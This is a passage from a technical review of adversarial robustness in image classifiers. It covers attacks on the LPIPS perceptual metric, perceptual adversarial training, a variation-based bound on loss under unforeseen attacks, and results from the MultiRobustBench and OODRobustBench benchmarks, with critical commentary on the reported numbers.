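LPIPS depends on a neural network, which an attacker can fool. If it assigns a large distance to an invisible change, that change exceeds PAT's distance limit and is left out of training. PAT also wastes training on images that no longer resemble the original when LPIPS assigns a small distance to an obvious change.

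PAT's robustness seems specific to the distance network used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked a PAT-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 with LPA. Its accuracy was at least 39.6% when its own activations set the bound, but at most 4.2% when AlexNet's did, even though they had doubled the AlexNet bound to make the two roughly comparable. This may be partly because a bound on the classifier's own activations limits how far an attack can move its late activations, from which it computes the label. The AlexNet bound doesn't limit those activations in the same way.

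Ghildyal and Liu later attacked LPIPS directly in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), using StAdv to warp images so that LPIPS gave inaccurate similarity scores. The warped images also caused errors in similarity measures that the attack had not targeted.

In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) attacked LPIPS with L∞ noise. Their test used images for which people had already picked which of two distorted versions looked closer to the original. On distortions produced by neural networks, LPIPS scored 83.5% for agreement with people's choices, but only 68.4% after an attacker changed one of the images by up to 8/255. R-LPIPS, their adversarially trained version, scored 83.0% without the attack and 74.8% with it. It keeps the same AlexNet and retrains only the weights on its channels.

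They also found that L∞ noise of up to 0.05 could push the LPIPS distance above 0.5 for nearly every ImageNet-100 image they tested. They call such noise nearly imperceptible, but 0.05 is about 13/255, and participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' study noticed L∞ attacks of only 8/255 in 39% of pairs. The experiment shows that LPIPS can exaggerate a small pixel change, but it doesn't show that the change was invisible.

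When Ghazanfari and colleagues replaced LPIPS with R-LPIPS in the attacks on CIFAR-10, PAT's accuracy fell almost to zero. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a limit of 0.5 on whichever distance the attack uses.

| Network | PPGD, LPIPS | PPGD, R-LPIPS | LPA, LPIPS | LPA, R-LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT-self | 13.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| PAT-AlexNet | 26.6 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 0.2 |

Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that PAT is highly vulnerable to attacks bounded by R-LPIPS. But a limit of 0.5 may be much looser under R-LPIPS than under LPIPS, because R-LPIPS gave very small distances to images that LPIPS placed beyond 0.5. The attacker may simply have been allowed to change the images more. They show examples they describe as invisible to the human eye, but did not run a human study to match the two limits. They leave training a classifier against R-LPIPS to future work.

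Bezirganyan (2023), in *Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?*, found that LPIPS could not put norm-bounded attacks on the same scale as Wasserstein attacks, which limit how much pixel brightness moves and how far. This contradicts the main reason for using LPIPS in PAT, at least for an attack type that Laidlaw and colleagues did not include in their study.

Newer distances are harder to attack. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, on adversarial examples. The resulting distance is robust, and it agrees with human judgements better than existing distances do before any fitting to those judgements and about as well as the best ones after fitting.

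*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It builds the distance on a network whose output never changes by more than its input does, measured in L2 norm, so no attack can alter the distance much with a small L2 perturbation. But the guarantee covers only an L2 ball, so it gives little assurance against warps and recolourings that are hard to see but have a large L2 norm.

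## A bound on the loss from trained to unseen attacks, 2022

Perceptual adversarial training enlarges the set of changes that a classifier trains on, in the hope that the set will include future attacks. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, by Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, covers the case where a defender chooses an attack to train against and then faces an attacker who can do more than that attack allows. They asked how far the classifier's loss can rise, and whether training can limit the rise without knowledge of the new attack.

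### Source and target threat models

The source threat model S is the set of changes used in training, and the target threat model T is the set available to the attacker at test time. For an image x, S(x) and T(x) contain every image that the attacker can turn x into under each model, including x itself. For a classifier f with loss ℓ on one image, L_S(f) is the average over images x of the largest ℓ in S(x), and L_T(f) is the same average for T(x). Adversarial training is meant to make L_S(f) small.

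If T lies inside S, training has already covered it. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal call an attacker unforeseen only if T contains everything in S and more. Raising an L∞ budget from 8/255 to 12/255 fits this definition. Switching from L∞ noise to StAdv does not, since warping cannot reproduce most L∞ noise. To make such cases fit, Dai and colleagues let the attacker choose between the training attack and the new one for each image. Their accuracies are therefore mostly union accuracies, which cannot exceed the accuracy under the new attack alone.

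The loss that a defender sees in training can differ from the loss at test time for two reasons:

$$L_T(f)-\hat L_S(f)=\big(L_T(f)-L_S(f)\big)+\big(L_S(f)-\hat L_S(f)\big)$$

Here L̂_S is the adversarial loss on the training images. The first bracket comes from the change of attack, and the new bound limits it. The second is ordinary overfitting, which earlier theory had studied.

### Variation and the bound

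The bound splits the network f into a feature extractor h and a final classifier g, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). It depends on a quantity called variation:

$$\mathcal V(h,N)=\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\max_{a,\,b\,\in\,N(x)}\|h(a)-h(b)\|_2\Big]$$

Here N is either set of changes. For each image, this takes the two permitted versions, a and b, whose features are furthest apart, and then averages that distance over all images. Suppose h has two features, with values (1, 2) for the original image and (1.5, 2) and (1, 3.2) for two perturbed versions. The largest distance is 1.3, between the two perturbed versions.

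If T contains S, then

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\le\rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal V(h,T)$$

ρ and σ are the Lipschitz constants of the loss and the final classifier. They limit how fast each function's output can change with its input. In the main experiments, h is the whole network, so the features are its ten output scores and σ is 1. For the cross-entropy loss, ρ is √2. If the variation on the target is 1, the new attack can therefore raise the average loss by at most 1.41. For comparison, a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30.

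The proof is short. For one image, let x₁ be the version in T with the highest loss and x₂ the version in S with the highest loss. Then

$$\ell(f(x_1),y)-\ell(f(x_2),y)\le\rho\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|_2\le\rho\sigma\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2$$

Since T contains S, both versions belong to T, so the distance between their features is at most the largest such distance between any two versions in T. Averaging over images gives the bound.

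The last step relies on the containment, so for a classifier trained on L∞ attacks, the theorem covers an attacker who can use either L∞ attacks or warping, but not one who can only warp images. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, later proved a related bound without this assumption.

S does not appear on the right-hand side of the bound, so the bound can't be used to tell which attacks are close to the one used in training. The bound is usually positive even when T and S are identical and the true gap is zero. A tighter version in the same paper measures how far the features of an image in T can be from those of the nearest image in S, and it falls to zero when the two sets match.

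### From source variation to target variation

A defender who doesn't know T cannot compute the variation on it. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal therefore assume an expansion function s, which limits the target variation in terms of the source variation for every network under consideration:

$$\mathcal V(h,T)\le s(\mathcal V(h,S)),\qquad s(0)=0$$

The function s never decreases, so lowering the variation on S also lowers the limit on T, even if the defender doesn't know s.

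For example, a linear score with weights w has a variation of 2ε‖w‖₁ over an L∞ ball of radius ε and 2ε‖w‖₂ over an L2 ball of the same radius. The L2 norm of the weights is never larger than their L1 norm, so making the L∞ variation small also limits the L2 variation. The paper proves that a linear expansion function exists between norm balls for any linear feature extractor that does not respond vastly more to some directions than to others.

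No such function exists in general if S contains only the original image, as in ordinary training, because every network then has zero variation on S, however unstable it is elsewhere. There is also no proof that one exists for deep networks, even from one norm ball to another.

### The regulariser

Variation regularisation adds the source variation to the usual adversarial training objective:

$$\min_f\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big]$$

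PGD approximates the first maximum as before. For the second, the trainer places two copies of the image at random points in the ball. At each of ten steps, it moves both copies in the direction that increases the distance between their features, then projects each back onto the ball. This search does not use the label. The trainer then updates the weights to lower both the adversarial loss and the distance.

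Jin and Rinard's manifold regularisation also compares two perturbed copies of an image, but it picks a random pair of opposite corners, while this method searches for the worst pair. TRADES compares a perturbed image with the clean one.

The extra search can triple the computation needed for training. With L2 training, a single step in each search was enough to reach 10.1% union accuracy, compared with 0.3% for ordinary ten-step adversarial training. The single-step version did not work well with L∞ training.

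### Results for L∞ and L2 training

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 networks, averaged over three training runs. The training budgets are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. In the L∞, L2 and StAdv columns, the attacker may also use the training attack. The union includes recolouring.

| Training | λ | Clean | Training attack | L∞, 12/255 | L2, 1 | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
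| L∞ | 0 | 83.0 | 47.4 | 27.8 | 24.7 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| L∞ | 0.1 | 81.8 | 48.7 | 29.9 | 25.0 | 6.3 | 3.5 |
| L∞ | 0.3 | 78.9 | 49.2 | 31.9 | 25.0 | 13.0 | 8.5 |
| L∞ | 0.5 | 74.2 | 48.6 | 33.1 | 24.6 | 19.9 | 13.4 |
| L2 | 0 | 88.3 | 67.2 | 6.8 | 35.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 0.25 | 87.4 | 68.8 | 11.6 | 39.6 | 10.3 | 5.9 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 86.1 | 68.8 | 13.1 | 41.5 | 18.7 | 8.7 |
| L2 | 1 | 84.7 | 67.4 | 13.6 | 41.1 | 33.7 | 11.6 |

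The regulariser helps most against StAdv, which warps images, although neither group of networks was trained on such images. It also makes the networks more robust to larger L∞ perturbations without reducing accuracy under the training attack. But it doesn't help L∞-trained networks against the L2 attack, where accuracy stays at about 25% for every λ.

L2 training gives the better trade-off between clean and union accuracy. At λ = 1 it loses 3.6 points of clean accuracy and gains 11.1 points of union accuracy, while L∞ training at λ = 0.5 loses 8.8 points of clean accuracy for a similar gain. A moderate λ can reduce clean accuracy much less. In a WideResNet-28-10 trained on L∞ attacks, λ = 0.3 raised union accuracy from 1.1% to 9.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.9% to 83.5%. Raising λ to 0.7 added another 4.9 points of union accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by 10.7 points.

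The best of these networks reaches 14.7% accuracy, only a little above the 10% expected from guessing. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) found in *MultiRobustBench* that all 16 defences they tested did worse than guessing in the worst case. Knowing the attacks in advance raises accuracy more than the regulariser does. With maximum training on all four attacks, a ResNet-18 reached 27.2%, with 77.8% clean accuracy.

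The recolouring results are hard to trust. In the main comparison, adding recolouring to the attacker's options did not lower the accuracy of the L∞-trained networks, and lowered that of the L2-trained ones by at most 0.2 points. But in a supplementary test, the regularised L2-trained network had 60.1% accuracy under recolouring alone, while the main comparison gives it 67.3% when the attacker can choose between recolouring and L2. An attacker with both options should do at least as well as one with only recolouring, so the main comparison probably used too weak a recolouring attack.

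The gains under L∞ and L2 attacks are better supported, because AutoAttack's gradient-free Square Attack found no errors that the other attacks had missed. The gains are largest under StAdv, but these were not checked with a gradient-free attack.

A further test covered JPEG, Elastic and the two perceptual attacks, again combined with the training attack. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the budgets in brackets. The regularised networks use λ = 0.5 for L∞ and λ = 1 for L2.

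| Training | JPEG (0.125) | L1-JPEG (64) | Elastic (0.25) | PPGD (0.5) | LPA (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 34.5 | 2.3 | 25.2 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| L∞, regularised | 36.6 | 7.3 | 29.6 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| L2 | 48.7 | 6.4 | 13.5 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| L2, regularised | 57.0 | 21.8 | 25.7 | 24.2 | 4.1 |

For L∞ training, the gains are small under every attack here, and the 2.2-point gain under the plain JPEG attack is one of the smallest. For L2 training, the gains are several times as large, except under LPA, which still defeats the network almost completely.

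### Training on recolouring, warping and perceptual distance

The same regulariser works with other training attacks, but it doesn't make a classifier robust to every attack. When Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal trained a ResNet-18 on recolouring, regularisation with λ = 1 raised its accuracy at a larger recolouring budget from 21.8% to 66.0%. Under StAdv, accuracy rose only from 0.0% to 0.2%.

Much of the recolouring gain came from better training on the original attack. Without the regulariser, the network was 86.6% accurate against the ten-step attack it had trained on but 39.1% against a 100-step version with the same budget. With the regulariser, it was 72.9% accurate against the 100-step version.

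For perceptual adversarial training, the variation search moves two copies of the image apart and penalises each copy for exceeding the LPIPS bound. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50 networks, with LPIPS distances computed by a fixed AlexNet. Each attack column covers a single attack, and the union covers all of them except LPA. The network with a bound of 1 and λ = 0 is PAT-AlexNet, included for comparison.

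| LPIPS bound | λ | Clean | Union | LPA | StAdv | ReColorAdv | L2, 1 | L∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 86.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 60.8 | 44.3 | 38.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 86.9 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 64.6 | 40.6 | 34.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1 | 24.9 | 29.7 | 44.9 | 80.5 | 37.1 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 71.6 | 27.8 | 9.8 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 33.3 | 28.7 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 72.5 | 28.8 | 30.8 | 61.8 | 70.7 | 35.1 | 29.4 |

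The 28.8% in the last row was a new best for union accuracy, but it is only one point above plain PAT's 27.8%. The network with the smaller bound and λ = 0.1 gives the more useful result. Its union accuracy is within 3 points of PAT's and its clean accuracy is 13.5 points higher, though it is about 7 points less accurate under both the L∞ and the L2 attack.

Doubling λ from 0.05 to 0.1 raises accuracy under StAdv from 9.4% to 44.9% and under LPA from 2.2% to 29.7%. This result needs repeating, because such a sudden jump could depend on the training run and there are no repeated runs for the perceptual networks. A gradient-free attack would also help show whether the network had become robust or only harder for gradient attacks to search.

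### How well the bound predicts the loss

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal had to estimate the expansion function to turn the bound into a prediction. They measured variation in 315 snapshots of 15 ResNet-18 networks for each training attack, then drew the lowest straight line from zero that lay on or above all the points. The slope was 1.72 with L∞ at 8/255 as the source and L∞ at 16/255 as the target, so target variation in these snapshots was at most 1.72 times source variation.

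For an unregularised L∞-trained network, the source variation was 4.90 and the source loss 0.93. The predicted limit on the loss at 16/255 is therefore

$$0.93+\sqrt2\times1.72\times4.90\approx12.85$$

The measured loss was 2.44. The table compares the predicted limits with the measured losses for networks with and without the regulariser.

| Training attack | Target attack | Limit, plain | Measured, plain | Limit, regularised | Measured, regularised |
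|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | L∞, 16/255 | 12.85 | 2.44 | 3.64 | 1.76 |
| L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | 7.86 | 0.93 | 2.64 | 1.27 |
| L∞, 8/255 | StAdv | 9.87 | 5.13 | 3.05 | 2.11 |
| L2, 0.5 | L∞, 8/255 | 18.52 | 2.65 | 5.38 | 1.77 |
| L2, 0.5 | L2, 1 | 1.91 | 1.93 | 1.16 | 1.51 |
| L2, 0.5 | StAdv | 16.51 | 12.26 | 4.88 | 2.10 |

Most of the limits are far too high to be useful as forecasts, and Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal acknowledge that the bound can be quite loose. For both plain networks, the bound also puts the attacks in the wrong order, with a higher limit for the L∞ target than for StAdv, even though StAdv does much more damage.

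For L2-trained networks attacked at a budget of 1, the measured loss exceeds the estimated bound. The theorem still holds, so one of its inputs must be wrong. In the regularised network, the loss rises by 0.66, which requires a target variation of at least 0.66/√2, or about 0.47, but the estimated variation is only 0.23. The search therefore missed at least half of the variation, unless the attack used to measure the source loss was too weak.

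The measured slopes also suggest that the search for L2 perturbations was weak. Doubling the L2 budget from 0.5 to 1 multiplied variation by at most 1.14, whereas variation in a linear network would double. The slope from L2 at 0.5 to L∞ at 8/255 was 16.12, compared with a maximum of about 3.5 for a linear network. Deep networks are not linear, but underestimating the L2 variation would produce both discrepancies.

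Variation is better at predicting the direction of change. In the L∞-trained network, the regulariser cut source variation by 80%, from 4.90 to 0.98. The gap between source and target loss fell by 67% for L∞ at 16/255 and by 80% for StAdv. In the L2-trained network, variation fell by about 74% and the gap by 49% to 89%, depending on the attack.

A smaller loss gap may not mean more correct labels. If a network halves all its output scores, its variation also halves, but every image keeps the same label. The adversarial loss discourages this but does not rule it out. In the L∞-trained network, the regulariser raised the source loss from 0.93 to 1.26 while accuracy under the same attack hardly changed, so the network had probably become less confident. This may be why the regulariser narrows the loss gap for L2 attacks on L∞-trained networks but does not change their accuracy at an L2 budget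 of 1.

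## Large benchmarks: average, worst case and prediction, 2023–2024

Until 2023, researchers who proposed a defence against unseen attacks usually tested it on a few attacks at strengths they chose themselves, so their results were hard to compare. Two benchmarks then ran the same attacks on many networks. MultiRobustBench covers 16 CIFAR-10 defences and tests each type of attack at 20 strengths. OODRobustBench tests each attack at only one strength but covers 706 networks, enough to measure how well robustness to one attack predicts robustness to another.

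### Nine attack types at 20 strengths

MultiRobustBench, by Dai and colleagues, uses nine types of attack and raises the budget for each in 20 equal steps. The table compares the largest budgets with those that earlier researchers used on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Largest budget | Earlier budgets |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 25.5/255 | 8/255 |
| L2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| L1 | 30 | 12 |
| ReColorAdv | 0.1 | 0.06 |
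| StAdv | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Elastic | 1 | 0.125 to 8 |
| JPEG | 0.2 | 0.03125 to 1 |
| L1-JPEG | 20 | 2 to 1,024 |
| PPGD or LPA, whichever succeeds | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The strongest norm-bounded attacks use 2.5 to 5 times the usual budgets, but the JPEG attacks are mild. L1-JPEG changes the coefficients by at most 20 in total, even though Kang and colleagues' reference networks were still 80.2% accurate at 64. A defence could therefore do well in these JPEG tests and still fail against a stronger JPEG attack.

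To save computation, Dai and colleagues search for the lowest strength at which the attack succeeds on each image, instead of running all 20. They halve the remaining range after each attempt, so five attempts are enough. This assumes that an attack that succeeds at one strength would also succeed at every higher one, which isn't always true because real attacks are imperfect.

### The competitiveness ratio

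Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so a plain average or union accuracy depends heavily on which attacks the tester includes. The competitiveness ratio (CR) corrects for this by comparing a network with specialists trained on each attack:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}(h)=\frac{100}{|K|}\sum_{P\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)},\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}(h)=100\times\min_{P\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

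Here h is the network, and K contains the 180 attacks plus the clean test images. In theory, acc\* is the best accuracy any network could reach under attack P. Nobody knows that number, so Dai and colleagues use the average accuracy of three ResNet-18 networks trained on P.

Suppose a network is 60% accurate under one attack, where the specialists reach 75%, and 2% accurate under another, where they reach 50%. The ratios are 80 and 4, so its average CR is 42 and its worst-case CR is 4.

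UAR also uses specialists, but it adds up the accuracies before dividing. CR divides first, so every attack counts equally.

Like UAR, CR has the weakness of depending on how well the specialists were trained. A large network can also score above 100, because ResNet-18 is small.

### High averages and near-total failures

The table lists the three best defences on each version of the score.

| Ranking | Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | CR |
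|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Meta Noise Generation, extra data | 88.9 | 67.76 |
| Average | L2 training, 1 million synthetic images | 91.8 | 65.44 |
| Average | Meta Noise Generation | 81.5 | 63.54 |
| Worst case | PAT with variation regularisation | 72.5 | 3.30 |
| Worst case | PAT-AlexNet | 71.6 | 3.04 |
| Worst case | Manifold regularisation | 72.1 | 2.47 |

The network with the best average keeps about two thirds of the specialists' accuracy across all these attacks. Meta Noise Generation trains on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, which, together with clean images, account for 16 of the 181 tests. The L2-trained network's training covers 5 tests, yet it scores only 2.3 points less, so training on more norms was not essential for a good average.

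The worst-case scores are very low. Specialist accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a CR of 3.30 means that at least one attack cuts the network's accuracy to 3.3% or less, when guessing would give 10%. The order of the top three also means little. If the specialists were 60% accurate under the deciding attack, the gap between 3.30 and 3.04 would be about 16 of the 10,000 test images.

These three defences rank fourth, fifth and sixth on average CR and have the lowest clean accuracies of all 16. Dai and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off between clean accuracy and worst-case robustness. PAT's results at different training bounds are consistent with this, but worst-case scores this close to zero are weak evidence.

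Dai and colleagues also report a stability constant, meant to show whether accuracy changes sharply between attacks of similar difficulty. They pair each attack used in training with other attacks whose difficulty is within 3 points of its own, then divide the difference in accuracy by the difference in the specialists' error. The constant is the largest of these ratios. PAT-AlexNet scores 5,823 and its regularised version scores 4,947 (lower is better).

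Accuracy can differ by at most 100 points, so a score of 5,823 requires two attacks whose difficulty differs by less than 0.02 points, or two images in 10,000. Retraining the specialists with new random seeds could easily change such a small difference. Variation regularisation improves the constant for L∞, L2 and perceptual training, but the exact scores deserve little weight.

### Why warping was hardest

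Average CR across the 16 defences was lowest against the two warping attacks, Elastic and StAdv. The best score against Elastic was 38.48, from an L∞-trained network that used synthetic data, and the best against StAdv was 50.35, from PAT.

Because CR divides by the specialists' accuracy, these low scores mean that networks trained on warping withstand it much better than the 16 defences, none of which had trained on it. The strength of the attack alone doesn't explain the scores. The other attacks mostly change pixels in place, and training on norm-bounded noise covers at least the mildest of those changes. Warping moves content from one pixel to another, which can change values at a strong edge far more than the L∞ training ball allows.

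The two warping attacks also seem to need different defences. Elastic smooths its flow, so neighbouring pixels move together, while StAdv mostly shuffles pixels within small regions. PAT trains on altered images that are close to the originals as measured by a neural network, and this helped much more against StAdv than against Elastic. As PAT training went on, the worst-case CR generally improved for every unseen attack type except Elastic, for which it fell.

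Dai and colleagues tried to fix this by adding Elastic attacks with a budget of 0.7 to PAT and training on whichever attack gave the higher loss. The training curves hardly changed. Perhaps the network rarely trained on an Elastic example because the perceptual attack nearly always gave the higher loss.

### The JPEG and recolouring profiles

Dai and colleagues also trained their own PAT networks with an LPIPS bound of 0.5. They varied the network size by using ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers, and the amount of training data by adding 1 million synthetic images from a diffusion model. The table shows the effect on the worst-case CR within each type of attack.

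| Attack | Larger network | Extra data |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG and L1-JPEG | Worse | Better |
| L∞, L2, L1 and perceptual | Worse | Better |
| Elastic | Worse | No better |
| ReColorAdv | Better | Much worse |
| StAdv | Better | Much worse |

The JPEG attacks follow the same pattern as the norm-bounded ones. This fits Laidlaw and colleagues' ImageNet-100 results, where L2 training worked about as well as perceptual adversarial training (PAT) against JPEG attacks, probably because JPEG's cosine transform preserves the L2 norm of a change to the image.

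Recolouring follows the same pattern as StAdv. This is more surprising, because L∞ training helps considerably against recolouring, as it does against norm-bounded attacks, but very little against StAdv. These networks were trained with PAT, which uses perceptual distance and resists both attacks particularly well. Extra data may make such a network more like a norm-trained one, improving its accuracy under small pixel changes but removing some of the resistance PAT had added. Tightening PAT's bound had a similar effect, raising L∞ accuracy slightly and lowering StAdv accuracy sharply.

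The recolouring results cover only ReColorAdv. Dai and colleagues did not rank attacks that change only one of hue, saturation, brightness or contrast, because they found these attacks much weaker.

### Predicting one robustness from another

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers 706 networks: 396 L∞-trained and 239 L2-trained CIFAR-10 networks, and 71 others, most of them for ImageNet. Of these, 187 came from RobustBench and other published work. The team trained the other 519, using 20 architectures and several training methods.

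The benchmark has six unseen attacks. Four are the same for every CIFAR-10 network: PPGD and LPA at 0.5, StAdv at 0.05 and ReColorAdv at 0.06. The bounds of the other two, L∞ and L2, depend on how the network was trained. According to the OODRobustBench site, L∞-trained networks are tested against L∞ at 12/255 and L2 at 0.5, while L2-trained networks are tested against L∞ at 8/255 and L2 at 1. The six do not include JPEG or Elastic attacks.

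For each unseen attack, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a network's accuracy under that attack from its accuracy under the training attack. R² is the share of the variation between networks that the line explains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The slope is the predicted gain in accuracy under the unseen attack for each extra point under the training attack. The "At 100%" columns give the predicted accuracy, in per cent, for a network with 100% accuracy under the training attack. They are calculated from the published slopes and intercepts, so rounding may shift them by a few points.

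| Unseen attack | R², L∞-trained | Slope | At 100% | R², L2-trained | Slope | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.98 | 0.96 | 79 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 55 |
| L2 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 79 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 66 |
| ReColorAdv | 0.83 | 1.1 | 117 | 0.52 | 1.0 | 71 |
| PPGD | 0.29 | 0.21 | 18 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 17 |
| StAdv | 0.10 | 0.13 | 12 | 0.33 | 0.064 | 4 |
| LPA | 0.02 | 0.026 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.059 | 3 |

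Robustness in one norm predicts robustness in another quite well, with an R² above 0.7 in every case, but progress can carry over only partly. For L∞-trained networks, 10 more points of accuracy under the training attack bring only about 3.6 more under L2.

L∞ robustness also predicts robustness to recolouring, with an R² of 0.83. This supports Laidlaw and Feizi's early finding that L∞ training transfers to their recolouring attack. But the correlation weakens when Li and colleagues remove the less accurate and less robust networks, so L∞ robustness is less useful for choosing between the best ones. The correlation is also weaker for L2-trained networks.

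Norm robustness hardly predicts robustness to StAdv or LPA. For LPA, this is partly because the attack defeats nearly every network. Even at 70% accuracy under L∞, the line predicts only about 1% under LPA. The order of the networks is somewhat more predictable than their exact accuracies, with a rank correlation of 0.55 under LPA and 0.44 under StAdv. Someone choosing among L∞-trained networks would therefore learn only a little about their robustness to StAdv from the RobustBench ranking.

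### Ceilings of 52% and 35%

Li and colleagues extended these lines to estimate the best that current methods could achieve:

$$\text{ceiling}=100\times\text{slope}+\text{intercept}$$

Li and colleagues fitted a line to the average accuracy over all six unseen attacks. At 100% accuracy under the training attack, the line reaches 52% for L∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks and 35% for L2-trained ones. They conclude that better norm robustness alone is unlikely to make a network robust to unseen attacks. The nearly flat lines for StAdv and LPA support that conclusion, but the 52% and 35% ceilings are much less reliable.

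The published L∞ ceiling of 52% includes a predicted accuracy of about 117% under recolouring, which is impossible. The ceiling should equal the average of the six L∞ predictions in the table, because the lines behind them were fitted to the same networks with the same predictor. That average is 51%, which matches the published figure allowing for rounding. Capping the recolouring prediction at 100% lowers the ceiling to about 48%.

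The lines also extend well beyond the data. The most robust L∞-trained network in the benchmark has 70.7% accuracy under the training attack, so the L∞ line is extrapolated from there to 100%. At 90%, roughly the human limit that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated, the L∞ line with recolouring capped gives about 46%.

The best L2-trained network on the leaderboard already exceeds the predicted L2 ceiling. It averages 36.65% under the unseen attacks, although its accuracy under the training attack is only 84.97%. The forecast probably failed because of how Li and colleagues assembled the collection. They found that the networks they had trained themselves and the published L2-trained ones follow different trends, most clearly under PPGD. A single line fitted to both groups describes neither well, and the published networks matter most for forecasting the best possible result.

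The ceilings also don't show that L∞ training is better than L2 training, because the L2-trained networks faced L2 attacks at twice their training budget, while the L∞-trained ones faced L∞ attacks at only 1.5 times theirs. This difference makes it hard to compare the groups' average drop in accuracy from the training attack to the unseen ones (18 points after L∞ training and 42 after L2 training). When Kaufmann and colleagues tested both on the same eight attacks, L2 training did slightly better.

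### Norm attacks on JPEG-compressed images

OODRobustBench runs norm attacks on JPEG-compressed images, though it has no JPEG attack. The attacker starts with a compressed image and can change each colour value by up to 8/255. This tests whether robustness to norm attacks still holds after ordinary compression.

Li and colleagues do the same with the other 14 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and with four alternative sets of test images. On average, L∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks lose 18 points of robust accuracy. JPEG compression is one of the milder changes. When they extrapolate to a perfectly robust network, JPEG has the third-highest ceiling of the 15 corruptions, after changed brightness and pixelation.

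On the full ImageNet, which has larger images, the fitted line for JPEG has a slope of 0.81 and an R² of 0.97. A network that is 50% accurate under attack on the original images would therefore be about 41% accurate on compressed ones. The line for fog predicts only about 2%.

Fog and changed contrast are also among the most harmful corruptions on CIFAR-10, where they lower accuracy by 30 and 32 points. This is consistent with the earlier conjecture about lost contrast.

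The same tests again show that robustness to ordinary corruption indicates little about robustness to attacks. CARD-Deck, which ranked first on RobustBench's corruption leaderboard when Li and colleagues tested it, has 83.5% accuracy on the changed images without an attack, but its average accuracy under the unseen attacks is 0.0%.

### Model size and extra data

The two benchmarks seem to disagree about larger networks. Dai and colleagues found that ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally had a higher CR than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. This held for training on L∞, L2 or perceptual attacks, and for training on three norms together. They suggest that larger networks overfit to the attack used in training. But Li and colleagues report that larger networks are more robust to unseen attacks. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results for L∞-trained WideResNets, with accuracy in per cent.

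| Network | Parameters (millions) | Extra data | L∞, 8/255 | Unseen average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | Synthetic | 60.9 | 33.6 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | Synthetic | 64.3 | 34.1 |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 415 | Synthetic | 64.8 | 33.9 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | None | 57.2 | 29.4 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | Synthetic | 66.2 | 33.7 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | Real | 66.0 | 34.0 |

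The first three rows come from one training recipe and the last three from another. In the first group, a network with 11 times as many parameters gains 3.9 points under the training attack but only 0.3 under the unseen ones, where the largest network does slightly worse than the middle one. Results on both benchmarks therefore suggest that a larger network mostly improves robustness to the attack it was trained on.

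The choice of attacks may explain most of the remaining disagreement. In Dai and colleagues' PAT experiments, larger networks did better under StAdv and ReColorAdv but worse under JPEG and Elastic. OODRobustBench includes StAdv and ReColorAdv but not JPEG or Elastic. The WideResNets in the first group were also trained on synthetic images, which would reduce overfitting, while Dai and colleagues trained their ResNets without extra data.

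Extra training data helps more than a larger model. In the second group, the extra data raises average accuracy under unseen attacks by more than 4 points. The fitted line predicts about the same gain from the rise in L∞ accuracy alone, so the data doesn't seem to add much robustness beyond that.

Dai and colleagues also found that extra data raises average CR for every training attack they tried. Their ResNet-18 with PAT and synthetic data reached 69.14, which they call a new best. But they tested it with weaker norm attacks than those used for the leaderboard's 67.76, and they acknowledge that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

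However, extra data made little difference to the worst-case CR after PAT or L∞ training, lowered it after L2 training and raised it only after training on three norms. OODRobustBench reports an average over its unseen attacks, and an average can hide a loss under one attack. In Dai and colleagues' PAT networks, for example, extra data raised accuracy under both norm attacks but lowered it under StAdv.

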